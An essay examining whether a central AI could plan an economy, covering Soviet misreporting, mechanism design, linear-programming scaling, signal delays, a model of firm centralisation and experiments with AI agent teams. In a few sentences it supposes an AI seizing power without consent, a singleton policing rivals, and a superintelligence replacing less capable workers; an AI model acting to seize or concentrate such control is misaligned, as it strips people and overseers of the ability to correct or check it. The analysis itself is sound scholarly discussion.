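People have less reason to be honest when their reports affect what they receive or have to do. Soviet planners drew up tables comparing the expected supply of each material with its expected uses. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, call this method, known as "material balances", the most common way of gathering information in actual central planning. Many of the figures came from the enterprises themselves. A manager who revealed that his factory could produce more was likely to get a higher target the next year, and he could lose his bonus if he missed it. Soviet émigrés told the American economist Joseph Berliner, who published his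 findings in 1957, that managers hid capacity and asked for more materials than they needed. In Soviet Uzbekistan, officials spent years reporting cotton that nobody had grown, and Moscow paid for it.

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who have private information. Leonid Hurwicz, one of its founders, had been a student of Hayek's, as Kiesling notes. He introduced the idea of incentive compatibility. In the simplest case, a rule is incentive-compatible if everyone does best by telling the truth. Such rules exist, but they usually involve a tradeoff.

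Suppose a tile factory can make either 100 or 80 crates a month, and the planner does not know which. A full month's work costs £8,000 in wages in either case, and the planner wants to pay no more than the work costs. A factory that can make 100 crates can claim that it can make only 80, receive £8,000, finish in four-fifths of the month and keep the remaining time, worth £1,600. To get an honest report, the planner has to offer at least £9,600 for 100 crates, which a factory that can make only 80 cannot accept. The planner then spends at least £1,600 more than it would have if it had known the factory's capacity.

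The planner could make lying less attractive by ordering only 40 crates, for £4,000, from any factory that reports a low capacity. A strong factory that lied would then gain only £800 in free time, so the extra payment needed to keep it honest falls to £800. But every weak factory would stand idle for half the month. If each crate is worth £150 to society and costs a weak factory £100 to make, society loses £2,000 per weak factory. With nine strong factories and one weak one, the planner saves £7,200 in payments and society loses £2,000 in output, but with five of each, the saving is £4,000 and the loss is £10,000.

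The cost rises further if the planner uses what it learns to set later terms. Suppose the factory reports honestly in January, and the planner then demands 100 crates for £8,000 in each of the other eleven months. By lying all year, the factory could have gained 12 × £1,600 = £19,200, so the January payment has to include at least that much extra. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A planner can avoid it by promising not to use the January report in later months, but the factory has to believe the promise. A singleton might find it harder than a government does to convince the factory, because no court or rival could make it keep the promise.

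A more intelligent planner would still face these problems, because they come from what the planner does not know. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that even in a simple economy of traders, no rule can always do three things at once: produce an efficient result, leave nobody worse off than if they had refused to trade, and make honesty everyone's best policy. A planner with enough power could force people to take part, but that would not reveal what they privately know.

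Better information reduces the cost. If an AI could estimate the factory's capacity to within five crates from its electricity use and machine records, a strong factory could hide at most five crates, and honesty would cost about £400 a month. The AI could also run the factory with machines that had no interest in free time. But it would have more difficulty checking how much people want things or how unpleasant they find their work. A patient who exaggerates her pain to get earlier treatment may have the same scan results as one who doesn't.

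### Measures that stop working

Accurate reports can mislead too. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could because the plan counted output in tonnes. The factories could report the weight truthfully, and weight may have been a fair guide to output until their rewards depended on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to become unreliable once people treat it as a target.

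In a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev gives a similar example. Soviet planners set an enterprise's profit as a percentage of its costs, so an enterprise that spent more earned more and had an obvious incentive to waste money. Maltsev, a fierce opponent of socialism, blames this one rule for ruining whole economies, which is surely too simple.

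Weighing chandeliers more accurately would not have made them better. A more intelligent planner could choose measures closer to what it wants, combine many of them and keep some secret, but it would still need to know what it wants. Albert and Hahnel note that planning procedures based on trial prices or quantities can give a board enough information for an efficient plan only under certain conditions, and assuming the board already knows the social welfare function. This function ranks all possible outcomes by how good they are for society. Nobody has written down such a ranking for a real society, so planners use substitutes such as tonnes, profits or years of life.

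Inferring what people want from their behaviour can fail in the same way. Suppose an AI gives each household heating fuel according to how much it burned last winter, since cold or elderly people tend to burn more. Once households realise this, some will leave the heating on with the windows open. The AI can try to allow for this, and the households can change their behaviour again. An essay from the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI and human flourishing, argues more generally that people's expectations shape the economy and shift when a planner observes or intervenes, so there is "no fixed economy waiting to be measured".

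That argument overstates the difficulty for many facts, since a coal seam stays the same size whatever the planner does. It is much more convincing for wants, effort and trust. A superintelligence might understand people well enough to detect most of their attempts to game its measures. Its advantage would be smaller if people had capable AIs of their own to work out what it rewards.

### How far do human failures carry over?

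The political scientist James Scott described a different kind of planning failure in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that states simplify the places they govern so that officials can count and tax them. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often spruce, whose timber they could easily measure. The first generation of trees grew well, but the next grew noticeably worse, partly because the new forests lacked the variety of plants and animals, unrecorded in the foresters' accounts, that had helped keep the soil fertile.

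An AI would have less need to simplify, because it could keep records of the soil and the insects as well as the timber. But an AI with the job of running bakeries efficiently would still have a reason to make them all alike, because identical bakeries are easier to supply than a mixture of old family shops. One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay suggests that Scott is more relevant here than Hayek. The reader argues that a state with machine vision, sensor networks and language models could plan far more ambitiously than states do now, and could do significant damage even if it never planned everything.

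Chile's Project Cybersyn is the best-known attempt to use computers to help manage a socialist economy. Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* presents it as a successor to Lange's idea, but it was much less ambitious than solving equations for the whole economy. From 1971, the British consultant Stafford Beer and a Chilean team began linking state-run factories to the capital by telex, which sends typed messages over wires. Factories were to send in a few figures each day, and a computer program would check them for unusual changes. The factory would have time to fix a problem before the alert went to a higher level. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, the government used the telex network to locate its supplies and working trucks. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before the complete system was in regular use. Cybersyn therefore never tested whether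 a computer could plan an economy, though its use during the strike suggests that quick, incomplete information can be very useful in an emergency.

The Soviet Union is a much longer test, but its planning failed for several reasons at once. Its planners had slow, incomplete data and little computing power, and an AI would share neither weakness. They also received reports from people who could suffer for telling the truth. An AI would have the same problem wherever it relied on people's reports to set their targets or rations. People might fear an AI even more than a ministry, since they could not hope to bribe or outlast it.

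Misreporting does less harm when the AI has a smaller job. A few dishonest factories hardly affect the national figures that a directing AI needs to set a carbon tax. A guarding AI has to deal with rival laboratories that have every reason to hide their work, but it can send inspectors wherever it is suspicious. A planning AI depends on honest reports from almost everyone. Some of the best ways to get good results without them involve planning less, such as letting the baker order her own flour and see from its price when it is scarce.

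## Could a central AI compute a plan in time?

Even with accurate and complete data, a central AI would have to compute a plan before the data went out of date. This is a problem of calculation rather than knowledge, and C4SS, an anarchist think tank, notes that people often confuse the two. Lange argued in an essay published in 1967, after his death, that computers had solved the calculation problem. Computers can now do much more of the work than critics of planning expected, but some of the hardest parts have little to do with computing speed.

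### Planning as a mathematical problem

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a general way to state such problems in 1939, while working on production plans for the plywood industry. Mathematicians call it linear programming. A linear programme has variables, the quantities the planner can choose; constraints, the limits on those choices; and an objective, the total the planner wants to maximise. "Linear" means that doubling an activity doubles both what it uses and what it yields.

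Suppose a bakery has 100 sacks of flour and 80 hours of oven time. A batch of bread takes two sacks and one hour, and a batch of cakes takes one sack and two hours. If a batch of bread is worth £40 to society and a batch of cakes £50, the planner has to choose the number of batches of bread (b) and cakes (c) that will

maximise 40b + 50c

subject to 2b + c ≤ 100 (flour) and b + 2c ≤ 80 (oven time), with neither b nor c below zero.

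The best plan is 40 batches of bread and 20 of cakes, worth £2,600 in total.

The calculation also gives each scarce resource a shadow price, which is how much the best total would rise if the planner had one more unit of it. Here a sack of flour has a shadow price of £10 and an hour of oven time £20. The planner can use these prices to judge new ideas. For example, a batch of pies that needs three sacks and one hour would use £50 of resources, so it is worth baking only if society values it at more than £50. Mises had argued that planners could not compare coal with labour unless somebody traded them. Shadow prices provide a common unit without any trade, but the values the calculation started with, £40 and £50, still have to come from outside it.

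### Shalizi's thousand years

A national plan has the same form, with vastly more variables. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) estimates how long it would take to compute. He assumed that planners would use interior-point methods, then the leading way to solve large linear programmes. In the worst case, the number of arithmetic steps grows in proportion to

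(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε),

where n is the number of variables, m is the number of constraints and ε is the error the planner will tolerate.

The formula fits these methods, which take roughly √(m + n) rounds and solve a set of equations in each round, using about (m + n) × n² steps. If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables, the total work grows as n^3.5. A thousandfold increase in n then multiplies the work by 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion. Accepting three correct digits instead of six only halves the time.

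Shalizi took his number of goods from the economist Alec Nove, who wrote that the Soviet Union had 12 million identifiably different products in 1983. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* gives the same number but also takes it from Nove, so it is not independent confirmation. Shalizi warns that the count hides differences in quality and may leave out services.

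Geography would matter more than an error in the count. A coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each good in each place. With a thousand places, 12 million variables become 12 billion. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve the smaller problem in one second. The larger one would then take about 30 billion seconds, or a thousand years.

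Shalizi's arithmetic is right, but the formula gives an upper limit, and real problems are usually much easier. Taken literally, it implies more than 10^24 steps for the problem with 12 million variables, which would take a desktop computer doing 100 billion steps a second around two million years. Yet Shalizi reports that commercial software in 2012 could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, largely because most of the numbers in such problems are zero. They are zero because each product uses only a few of the economy's goods. Bread, for example, requires flour and an oven but no aspirin or railway track.

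In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song also lowered the upper limit by proving that the work need grow only as about n^2.37. That would reduce Shalizi's thousand years to about five months. But their proof relies on impractically cumbersome methods of multiplying tables of numbers.

### Faster ways to solve it

Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell had already used those zeros to argue that planning was feasible. An input-output table lists how much of each product goes into making every other product. For a table of 10 million products, they estimated that the standard way of solving the equations would take a supercomputer of the mid-1980s about 1.5 million years. Repeatedly improving an initial guess would take about three years. But if each product has only about a hundred direct inputs, the computer could skip the zeros and finish in 17 minutes.

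Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, replied that this method calculates what a given plan requires but does not choose the plan. Once somebody has decided to bake a thousand loaves in electric ovens, it can calculate how much flour and electricity they need, but not whether gas ovens would be better or whether to make fewer loaves and more cakes. He called it "preposterously optimistic" to think that this calculation was the hard part, because a planner would have to repeat it many times to find a good plan.

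Computers have since become very good at doing it repeatedly. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) surveys methods that run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips also used to train AI models. The computer starts by guessing the quantities and shadow prices. In each round it adjusts the quantities to suit the prices, adds up the resources they would use, and raises the price of anything in short supply, much as Lange's board would. Each round takes little computation because the computer can again skip the zeros.

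Li, Huang and colleagues explain in *D-PDLP* (2026) that interior-point methods are harder to speed up in this way because they depend on long sequences of steps that chips cannot easily share. Their solver worked out how to send many goods through a shared network, a problem with 126 million variables, in 504 seconds on eight GPUs, compared with 2,943 seconds on one. The solver builds on *cuPDLPx* (2025), which was two to six times as fast as an earlier GPU solver.

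In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) report that their solver took just under ten minutes on eight GPUs to solve a problem with 1.2 billion variables, compared with 21 hours in an earlier test on ordinary processors. On 76 GPUs, it took about 32 minutes to solve a problem with 13.6 billion variables, more than in the plan that Shalizi expected to take a thousand years.

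But this larger problem was artificial and had only about two million constraints. A plan for 12 million goods in a thousand places would need billions of constraints, because the supply of each good must cover its use in each place. The number of variables is also a poor guide to difficulty. The same solver failed on a benchmark called Heat Source Hard, which has only 32 million variables.

It is also unclear how fast solving time grows with the size of the problem. In *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* (2026), doubling the size of a problem made it take 1.9 times as long. If that continued, a problem a thousand times larger would take roughly a thousand times as long, instead of 30 billion times. But the solver ran for 60,000 rounds at every size, so the test measured only the time per round, and larger problems may need more rounds to reach a good answer. Adding chips doesn't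 always speed things up. Deza and colleagues found that 4,000 rounds of a Mediterranean shipping problem took 107 seconds on one GPU and 113 seconds on four, because the four had to keep exchanging data.

Nobody has computed a complete plan for a national economy, but the thousand-year estimate is no longer a good reason to think it's impossible. A superintelligence would probably find better methods, and it could build more chips. A directing AI might not need such a plan. As Shalizi points out, central banks plan by setting certain prices, which probably takes much less calculation.

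### What a faster computer cannot settle

Linear programmes leave out economies of scale. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, for example, costs almost as much with one passenger as with a hundred. Mathematicians call such problems non-convex, which means that a mixture of two workable plans may not work. One plan might build a steel mill in the north and another might build it in the south, but averaging the two would put half a mill in each place, and neither half could make steel.

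The planner then faces a series of yes-or-no choices, and each choice doubles the number of combinations. Fifty possible sites for a mill give more than a million billion combinations. Good software can usually rule out most of them without checking each one, and companies use it to plan routes and warehouses. But no known method is fast on every problem of this kind. A planning AI with millions of such choices would probably have to accept a plan it could not prove was best.

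Uncertainty can multiply the work in a similar way. If 20 independent events might or might not happen next year, there are more than a million possible futures, and a complete plan would cover what to do in each. The AI could plan for a sample of them and recalculate as news arrived. This might work very well for flour orders, because a bad order does little harm if the AI can correct it within the hour. It would help less with choosing where to build a dam, because nobody can move a finished dam.

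People also disagree about the objective. Kantorovich avoided putting a value on each good by having planners fix the proportions, such as three loaves to every cake, and then maximising output in those proportions. Somebody still has to choose the proportions, and voting may not settle that choice, even if everybody votes honestly. Suppose a third of voters rank hospitals first, housing second and railways third. Another third prefer housing, then railways, then hospitals, and the rest prefer railways, then hospitals, then housing. Two-thirds of voters then prefer hospitals to housing, two-thirds prefer housing to railways, and two-thirds prefer railways to hospitals. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they don't give the computer a consistent objective to maximise.

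Shalizi adds that citizens could vote on a summary of a plan but not on its millions of details, and that filling them in also involves decisions about what matters. An AI could fill in all the details, but it would then be making many of the value judgements itself.

### Do markets escape the same problem?

As far as anyone knows, computing the best prices is as hard as computing the best plan, so a planner cannot save work by computing only the prices. Computer scientists have shown that finding prices that balance supply and demand is probably intractable even in some fairly simple model economies. If no computer could find those prices in a reasonable time, traders in a market could not reliably find them either. Economies of scale also undermine the standard proofs that markets are efficient, partly because they tend to create monopolies.

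Real markets keep working without finding the ideal prices. Shalizi describes a model by the economist Rob Axtell in which people trade in pairs and get close to an equilibrium in time that grows as n², so a thousandfold increase in n multiplies the work by a million. But the result depends on the order in which people happen to trade, and it may not be good for society. Any market also gives more weight to what richer people want.

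The difficulty of the mathematics therefore doesn't show whether planning or markets would work better. Market results are imperfect, so a central AI could do better than a market without a perfect plan. It could even simulate the trades in Axtell's model if it had all the data the traders use.

### Central prices and local decisions

Decomposition can make a large plan manageable by dividing it into smaller problems linked by prices. As in Lange's scheme, each bakery works out its own flour order, and the centre adjusts the price of flour until the bakeries' orders match the supply. This reduces central calculation and also eases Hayek's problem.

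LinkedIn uses a version of this. *DuaLip-GPU Technical Report* (Dexter, Rahmattalabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver that matches users with campaigns or other items, subject to shared limits such as each campaign's budget. Once the solver has a price for each shared limit, it can work out each user's part separately. With 100 million users and 10,000 campaigns that each have one shared limit, the chips would have to share only 10,000 prices. The solver also adds a small penalty for large quantities. Without it, a tiny change in price could switch a user from one campaign to another, which would make the totals harder to balance.

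All of this happens inside one company's computers, so a planner can divide up the calculation without giving anybody else authority. But collecting every local fact takes time and money, and an efficient planning AI might leave the baker in charge of her orders because she already has the facts. The AI would then control the price of flour and very little else about her bakery.

Decomposition works best when the local units share only a few resources. Shalizi points out that all production needs labour, so a national economy does not split into independent parts. Prices for different kinds of labour can link the parts, but the more resources they share, the more prices the centre has to get right.

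Prices can also fail when there are economies of scale. Suppose a town needs 200 megawatts, and three identical power stations can each produce either 100 megawatts or nothing. Below a certain price none will run, and above it all three will. At exactly that price each station makes the same profit whether it runs or not, so the centre still has to tell one of them to stay off.

### How long messages take

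Even an AI that could calculate instantly would have to wait for messages. Light in a vacuum takes about 67 milliseconds to travel half the Earth's circumference, about 20,000 kilometres. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so a signal takes about 100 milliseconds to cover the same distance, or 200 there and back. Real cables follow longer routes, which add to the delay.

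A car on a motorway travels about six metres in 200 milliseconds, so its brakes need local control rather than instructions from the other side of the world. So do the switches that protect a power line from a short circuit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention algorithmic trading and combat drones as other cases where local machines have an advantage. But a flour order can wait a fifth of a second, and for most economic decisions on Earth, calculation causes much more delay than distance. Deza and colleagues' solver needed 32 minutes for its largest problem, nearly ten thousand times as long as the round trip through the fibre.

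Distance matters more if the centre and the local units have to exchange prices many times. Sixty thousand rounds at 200 milliseconds each would take more than three hours, even if every unit replied instantly. To finish sooner, the planner would have to use fewer rounds or gather the data in one place.

Mars is a much harder case because a signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way, or 6 to 44 minutes there and back. These times follow from the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres a second, and the distance from Earth to Mars, which varies between about 55 million and 400 million kilometres. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the round-trip delay as about 4.3 to 21 minutes, but these appear to be one-way figures. The longer delay strengthens their point that machines on Mars have to act on their own.

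When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its descent took about seven minutes and its signals took about 11 minutes to reach Earth, so it was on the ground before anyone on Earth could know it had entered the atmosphere. A settlement on Mars would have to deal with air leaks, fires and medical emergencies locally. Planners on Earth could still decide how many settlers to send or which crops to grow. But they could not easily run a joint economy with Mars by exchanging prices, because 60,000 rounds would take about eight months even with the planets at their closest.

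In general, a decision has to be made locally if it is needed before a report could reach the centre, the centre could decide and an order could come back. The centre can still influence such decisions by setting rules in advance, as Perseverance's programmers did, but at greater distances the rules have to cover much longer periods.

Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. If a rival AI appeared there, a central AI on Earth would learn about it more than four years late, and its order to stop the rival would take more than four years to arrive. The central AI would have to station a guard there beforehand that could act alone, and rely on that guard to keep the same aims.

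## Does AI make central decisions better than local ones?

A central AI might have all the facts and a plan ready in time and still decide worse than the people or machines on the spot. Central control helps when decisions affect one another, because one decision-maker can coordinate them, while local control helps when the person on the spot knows more or has more reason to make an effort. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig built a mathematical model of this tradeoff in 2025 and used it to argue that AI will move many decisions to the centre.

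### A headquarters and two managers

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in the same chain. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then decides how much effort to put in. A manager could spend her evenings learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, while headquarters improves its recipes. Finally, they run the business and bargain over how to divide what it earns, because no contract can cover everything that might happen. Each share depends on what that person could have earned without the others, so owning her café gives a manager a better bargaining position and more reason to make an effort.

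Brynjolfsson and Hitzig calculate the shares with the Shapley value, a standard formula from game theory. Each party's share is the average value it adds when the three parties arrive in random order. The managers cannot do business together without headquarters, so a manager who arrives before headquarters, as happens half the time, adds only what she can produce alone. One time in six she finds only headquarters there, and one time in three she finds both of the others. The same fractions determine how much she gains from extra effort.

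Two numbers describe the cafés. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the value of effort when a manager runs her café alone, as a fraction of its value when she runs it alongside headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose an extra hour of effort adds £60 to what a manager and headquarters can earn from one café. If the manager owns the café, she gets a sixth of that, or £10, plus half of what the hour would add if she worked alone, which is £30 × α. If headquarters owns both cafés, she has nothing to fall back on, but coordination raises the £60 to £60 × λ, and her sixth is worth £10 × λ. She also gets a third of what the hour adds to the whole chain, which is the same in both cases. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if

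10λ > 10 + 30α, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Owning both cafés never weakens headquarters' own incentive, so above this threshold everyone has at least as much reason to make an effort. That raises total earnings, because people in the model otherwise do too little. They bear the whole burden of their effort but receive only part of the benefit.

With α = 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so coordination has to make effort at least 60% more valuable to meet it. If a manager could achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough. Meeting the threshold is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership can also be better below it if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'.

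### When knowledge can move to the centre

The result changes if the manager cannot pass on some of her knowledge and her café is useless without it. Suppose headquarters owns both cafés and one manager leaves. Headquarters still has her oven but no longer knows what her customers want, so it has only one working café and nothing to coordinate it with. The other manager's sixth is then worth £10 whoever owns her café, and owning it herself adds the £30 × α. Headquarters' incentive is the same either way, so local ownership is always better. This is Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge, applied to ownership.

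AI can overturn this result by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's example, Walmart can use detailed sales records to learn about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream. Headquarters can then own both the café and the knowledge needed to run it, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Local ownership is no longer guaranteed to win, but central ownership is better only if the gain from coordination is large enough.

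### How much headquarters can handle

The last part of the model has N managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their cafés. Only those K cafés benefit from coordination. A manager still arrives before headquarters half the time, and she arrives last with probability 1/(N + 1). Otherwise, she arrives after headquarters but before at least one other manager. This happens with probability (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)), which is 1/6 when N is 2.

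Call this probability P, and let v be what an extra hour of effort adds when a manager and headquarters run one café together. Under central ownership, the incentives of all the managers add up to K × P × λv, leaving out the part that is the same either way. Under local ownership they add up to N × (Pv + αv/2). The central total is larger if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With two managers and no limit on processing, this condition is the same as the earlier one. It is also sufficient but not necessary, and it assumes that all the managers are alike.

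Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can process only ten of them, central ownership is worthwhile only if λ exceeds about 12, meaning that coordination makes effort about twelve times as valuable. If headquarters can process all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2. AI could make central ownership worthwhile even when coordination brings only a modest gain, by increasing the number of cafés headquarters can process.

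Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have good reasons to expect K to rise. They cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information a second, whereas the AI models of 2025 could take in from a few hundred to a couple of thousand pages at once and look up more in a database. A central office also simplifies communication. Connecting every pair among a hundred cafés would take 4,950 links, but connecting each café to headquarters takes only 100.

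### What the model assumes

The model covers ownership and effort inside a firm. It assumes the value of output is already settled, so it does not cover disagreements about what a society should produce. In the model, everyone also chooses the ownership arrangement together at the start, but an AI that seized power would not need anyone's agreement. If a machine does a manager's job, the effect of ownership on her motivation also matters less. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that local machines might still need some authority, because nobody can write instructions for every situation in advance.

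In the model, each café also gains the same amount from coordination, however many others headquarters coordinates it with. In practice the gain varies enormously. Power stations on the same grid have to match supply to demand from second to second, while a hairdresser in Leeds has almost no reason to coordinate with one in Lima. The same reasoning could therefore favour central control of electricity and local control of haircuts. Even within one chain, the formula for N managers adds up everyone's incentives, so central ownership can pass the test when headquarters can process only ten of 100 cafés, although the other 90 managers have less reason to make an effort than before.

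The result depends much more on another assumption, that separate businesses can't coordinate without a common owner. In the version with N managers, a group that includes headquarters and, say, 60 managers gains nothing from coordinating unless headquarters owns the cafés. If independent owners could coordinate just as well by agreement, central ownership would raise a manager's reward only in a group of just her and headquarters, which has a probability of 1 in 10,100 when there are 100 managers. The threshold would then be 1 + αN(N + 1)/2, or 1,011 in the example, even with unlimited processing capacity. Central ownership could still win because of headquarters' own effort, but the managers' incentives would hardly ever favour it.

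### Evidence from cookies and supermarkets

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in American retail. In the 1980s, the chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to forecast each shop's customer numbers and to give staff instructions on when to mix dough, which cookies to emphasise and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said that a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

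Walmart centralised on a larger scale. From 1987 it linked every shop by satellite to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, where managers could see the sales of each product as they happened. By 1991 its Retail Link system was generating each shop's replenishment orders. Managers at headquarters decided what every shop would stock and negotiated with the manufacturers. Both companies transmitted the kind of local, short-lived facts that Hayek had thought would have to stay with the person on the spot.

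Retail as a whole has also become more concentrated. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and have more than 40% today. Single-shop businesses accounted for about half of retail sales and jobs in 1977 and about a third in 2007. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. Companies that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow, mostly in sales rather than staff.

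But concentration measures how sales are divided among firms, and a huge company can still let its local managers make many decisions. Mergers and cheap imports can also help large firms grow. Most of these changes happened before modern AI, so they are evidence about the effects of older technologies such as satellites and databases. Anthropic's Project Vend was a more direct test, in which a language model made the key decisions for a small shop. The shop lost money and the model made some absurd choices, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect later models to do much better.

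Walmart and Amazon plan internally on an enormous scale, but they do so within a market, so even a perfectly run Walmart would not be a small version of a planned civilisation. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* notes that some Marxist economists see the two companies as planned economies made possible by technology. But Walmart can compare its prices with those of its rivals, and its customers can shop elsewhere. If headquarters stocks the wrong shoes, it soon finds out from lost sales. An AI that planned the whole economy would have no rivals to learn from in this way.

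### Could AI strengthen the local side?

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that AI could also move decisions away from the centre. In a franchise, headquarters staff have much of the know-how about marketing and supply chains, while the local manager often follows a manual. If an AI could supply that know-how to anyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage her stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation challenge as teams without it.

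In the model, AI would then raise α as well as K. If a café owner could achieve 80% alone instead of 20%, the threshold with two managers would rise from 1.6 to 3.4. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that headquarters' knowledge can also flow outwards, but they think central ownership will remain more attractive wherever local decisions depend heavily on one another. The model doesn't determine which effect will be larger.

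Goldfarb also points out that businesses can coordinate without a common owner. Shopify and Amazon's marketplace provide payments, logistics and data analysis to millions of small sellers, who still decide what to sell. But these sellers are only partly independent, because the platform sets the fees and the search rankings. A seller who falls to the tenth page of results may lose all their business.

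His argument also depends on AI spreading widely. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, which spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, which also supports his argument for now. His argument would fail if a leading company kept its best system to itself and pulled far ahead. Goldfarb acknowledges that wide access would also give more people the means to carry out cyberattacks or develop advanced weapons. Fear of those dangers could increase support for an AI guardian.

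He also doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism, though he leaves that question to others. His doubt is justified, because an economy can have larger firms and less local discretion and still be very far from having a single planner.

### Many decision-makers with one source of information

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) argues that better calculation would not make central planning safe. He writes that during the famine that killed about five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible. More data would have helped him extract more. In the model, a central decision is better if it raises total output, but rulers with different aims can turn the same information and coordinating power against the people they rule.

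Acemoglu also worries that language models may need a high degree of centralisation, and that a large share of humanity could end up getting its information from the same one, even without a central planner. Suppose a thousand bakers place their own flour orders but all ask the same AI how much bread they will sell. Ownership is still local, but if the AI underestimates demand before a holiday, all thousand bakeries will run out together. When bakers rely on their own judgement, some order too much and others too little, and many of their errors cancel out. Counting independent businesses would overstate how decentralised such an economy was.

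By July 2026 he was less certain. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him why he still worried when so many companies were using cheap open models. Acemoglu said he goes back and forth. In his view, the approach behind large language models is centralising because developers put all the data they can into one model, but competitors can copy the model. He saw about a 30% chance, a figure he admitted he was making up, that the profits will go to chip makers or companies that build applications instead of the developers of the main models. That would weaken the developers, but a single dominant chip maker could become a new centre of power.

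### Experiments with teams of AI agents

In slides for a September 2025 workshop, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accepted that AI might strengthen local decision-makers as much as the centre, but they pointed to emerging evidence that one AI agent often does better than a complicated team of them. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps and can use tools such as a web browser. Part of their evidence is a 2025 paper by Cemri and colleagues, who identified 14 ways teams of agents fail. The causes include unclear instructions, misunderstandings between agents and failure to check results.

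The largest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of model, task type and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same instructions and tools and the same total computing budget. In a centralised team, one agent assigned work to the others and combined their results. In a decentralised team, the agents all talked to one another and tried to reach a consensus. The average success rates on five of the six types of task were:

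| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On the sixth, which involved typing commands into a computer, centralised teams succeeded 27.8% of the time and single agents 34.4%.

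The type of task mattered much more than whether the team had a centre. In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's official filings while another looked at regulation and a third at its operations, so teams with and without a centre both did far better than a single agent. Making a wall in Minecraft takes three steps: looking up the recipe, putting the stone in place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check supplies that everyone could already see, and it used much of its budget on messages.

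Centralised and decentralised teams were never more than about five percentage points apart on the tasks in the table. Some of these gaps could be due to chance. The software tests, for example, used only 20 problems for each combination. Kim and colleagues also give overall averages of 46.6% for single agents, 46.3% for centralised teams and 47.7% for decentralised ones. The first two figures match the averages for only four of the six tasks. Across all six, the averages are about 46% for single agents and 44% for centralised teams.

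A central agent did help to catch some mistakes. Agents in centralised teams contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases, compared with 11.5% in decentralised teams, and were less likely to forget earlier information. The paper measures the extra work that coordination failures cause as a multiplication of errors, which was 17.2 times when agents worked separately and 4.4 times when a central agent checked them. The share of tasks that teams got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

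When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams on the web research task, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers. This held for all three companies' models. If a superintelligent AI relied on much less capable people or machines, they might likewise limit what it could achieve, at least until it replaced them.

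### What happens when the centre can overrule

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested the effect of authority more directly. Teams of five agents wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using product details and customer reviews. A hierarchical team and a flat team each wrote one report per laptop. The hierarchical team's manager could reject an agent's work and demand a revision up to twice, while the flat team's manager could only comment. The roles, models and data were otherwise the same.

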